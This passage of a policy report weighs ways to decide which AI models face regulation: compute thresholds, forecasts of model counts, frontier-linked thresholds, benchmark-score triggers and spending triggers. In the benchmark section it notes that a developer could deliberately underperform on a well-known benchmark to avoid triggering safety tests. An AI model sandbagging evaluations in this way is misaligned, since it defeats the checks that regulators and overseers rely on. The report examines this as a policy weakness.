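They also had to guess what share of each year's training compute the largest model would use, and allowed anything from about 5% to 50%. They ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median results, with 90% intervals in brackets.

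| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total to date | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total to date | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

On the median forecast, a regulator with a fixed threshold of 10^25 would have about 48 new models to examine in 2028, three times as many as a regulator whose threshold moved with the largest training run.

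Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% interval. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they built the model with data from those years and the intervals are wide. For 2021, the median estimate was 9 models within a factor of ten of the largest, but the actual number was 19. Their data also cover only notable models, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high.

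The forecast for 10^25 agrees well with the available counts. An Epoch AI list from about mid-2025 includes 33 models above that threshold and 22 more that might be above it. Developers released about two such models a month during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. At that pace, the total would have reached 45 by the end of 2025, the same as Kumar and Manning's median.

Only 12 developers made the 33 models. According to a statement in *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice for AI developers assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. Some of the 12 may not offer their models in the EU, but the small number of developers suggests that the number of models can grow without a similar rise in the number of companies a regulator deals with.

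There is less evidence for 10^26. Only two models on Epoch AI's list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027, plausibly between 10 and 80, and over 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's median for around the start of 2027 is 24. Both forecasts use the same database and extend past growth in compute, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. If other developers also kept most of their models below 10^26, as Sam McCandlish said Anthropic did in 2026, the count would be lower than forecast even though the models were no less capable.

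The counts are partly estimates of capability. When a developer hadn't disclosed enough to calculate compute, Epoch AI often inferred it from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute was known. In tests on such models, the inferred figure was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, but its scores implied 1.5 × 10^25. That second figure, its effective compute measured against Epoch AI's curve, is above the threshold. The difference is within the method's normal error, so it may not reflect real efficiency, but a regulator using a reference curve would face the same ambiguity.

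### A threshold tied to the largest training run

In Kumar and Manning's version of the formula-based threshold from the eighth section, the regulator would identify the largest model so far at the start of each three-month period. The duties would apply to any model trained in that period with at least a tenth of that model's training compute. Developers would know the threshold in advance, and the regulator's workload would stay roughly constant.

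The rule does not narrow the efficiency loophole and can widen it. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the compute of leading language models grows about fivefold a year. The threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP and, at that rate, would rise to 2.5 × 10^26 in a year. If efficiency improved tenfold in that time, another developer could match Grok 4 with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the new threshold. The developer would be exempt even if efficiency improved only threefold.

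If efficiency improves tenfold each year, the capability needed to reach a fixed threshold rises annually by the equivalent of a tenfold increase in compute. For the frontier-linked threshold, the annual rise is equivalent to a 50-fold increase.

This is acceptable if last year's best models have turned out to be harmless or society has adapted to them, but not if they are still dangerous. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model at hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Anyone can download such a model, so it may deserve more attention than an equally capable closed model. But a frontier-linked rule would cover it only if its training took enough compute.

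The largest run also may not produce the best model. A developer with outdated methods could raise the threshold enough to exempt Alder by training a huge but mediocre model. For reasons like this, Heim and Koessler think regulators should be able to override even an automatic threshold.

### Testing after a rise in scores

A benchmark trigger measures capability directly. Under Larsen's proposal from the second section, a company would run thorough safety tests after each 5% rise on a simple benchmark, such as a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A commenter asked why the proposal didn't count actual operations instead, and Larsen replied that after a large algorithmic improvement, two models trained with the same compute could differ greatly in capability.

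OpenAI's o1, discussed in the fourth section, scored 29 points higher than GPT-4o on a science test after a small amount of extra training. A rule that required tests after every five-point rise would have applied to o1, but one that required them after every doubling of raw compute would not have if o1 was built on GPT-4o.

However, a five-point rise doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. A rise from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's errors, while a rise from 90% to 95% removes half of them. Above 95%, a five-point rise is impossible and the rule stops working. The regulator then has to choose a harder benchmark and decide which score on it corresponds to the old score. So although a benchmark trigger doesn't require a reference algorithm, the regulator still has to revise it in much the same way as an efficiency baseline.

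Developers can also manipulate a benchmark, as explained in the second section. Heim and Koessler add that small changes in a question's wording can greatly alter a model's answers, and that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability. A developer that deliberately does badly on a well-known benchmark could lose customers, because developers advertise their scores, but it would lose almost nothing if it used the model only internally.

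Timing is the more serious limitation. By the time a finished model gets a high score, someone may already have stolen it or the company may have started using it. Developers could run the benchmark on partly trained versions, but o1's result suggests that a score can rise sharply late in training. Compute doesn't completely solve this problem either. Larsen points out that nobody can predict what a model trained with 10^26 or 10^28 FLOP will be able to do, and that a fourfold increase might produce dangerous abilities that the smaller model lacked. But a developer can at least report its planned compute before training starts.

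### A trigger based on spending

A spending trigger would apply to a company instead of a model. For example, any developer that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI might have to notify the regulator about every major model. This is closer to California's revenue test than to the cost tests in the fourth section, which are based on the cost of a single training run.

This would close the loophole for large companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic will spend almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure from July to September 2026, and that its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. Anthropic would be covered many times over, even if all its models took less than 10^26 FLOP. A company that finds a more efficient method is also likely to spend the savings on further training or research, so its total spending may not fall. That total also includes the experiments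 that lead to better methods, which most rules for counting a model's compute leave out.

An efficient newcomer would escape the rule. At the price assumed in the fourth section, Birch's training run costs about $34 million, so Birch could train a model as capable as Alder's while spending $100 million a year in total, far below the trigger. Small companies can more easily afford cheap training runs, so the rule would miss the developers that regulators are least likely to know about.

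The rule would also cover companies that spend heavily on running ordinary models for many customers, and it wouldn't identify which of a company's models the regulator should test. The law would have to count spending by subsidiaries and partners, since a developer could otherwise split its costs among several firms. The figure would need revising too. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and would have passed $1 billion in 2024 if its spending had grown fourfold.

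### Where a baseline would still add something

Some regulatory purposes don't require a baseline. To follow the most powerful models of the day, a regulator could combine a frontier-linked threshold with a power to designate efficient models that fall below it. A spending trigger suits duties that apply to a whole company, such as protecting employees who report dangers. Capability tests are the best basis for deciding whether a developer can release a finished model. Heim and Koessler suggest adding the number of users as a criterion to identify the most widely used models.

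A baseline would be most useful when developers differ greatly in efficiency and a rule has to mark a fixed level of capability before training starts. Examples include a license to train, an international limit on the size of training runs, and a duty to protect a model from theft during training. Benchmark scores come too late for these rules, and no raw compute threshold can separate Birch from Cedar, because both used the same amount of compute. But the developer would have to forecast its own efficiency gain, and the forecast would be least reliable for a new method.

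An agreed baseline could have a more modest use as a published statistic. Officials who revise a raw threshold need to know how quickly efficiency is improving, and the estimates from published models range too widely to give them a number. A public body could run a fixed reference method alongside the best openly available methods each year and report the difference in efficiency. It wouldn't need any company's secrets, and no developer's duties would depend directly on the result. The figure would leave out methods that the leading companies had kept secret, so officials would still have to add a margin for them.
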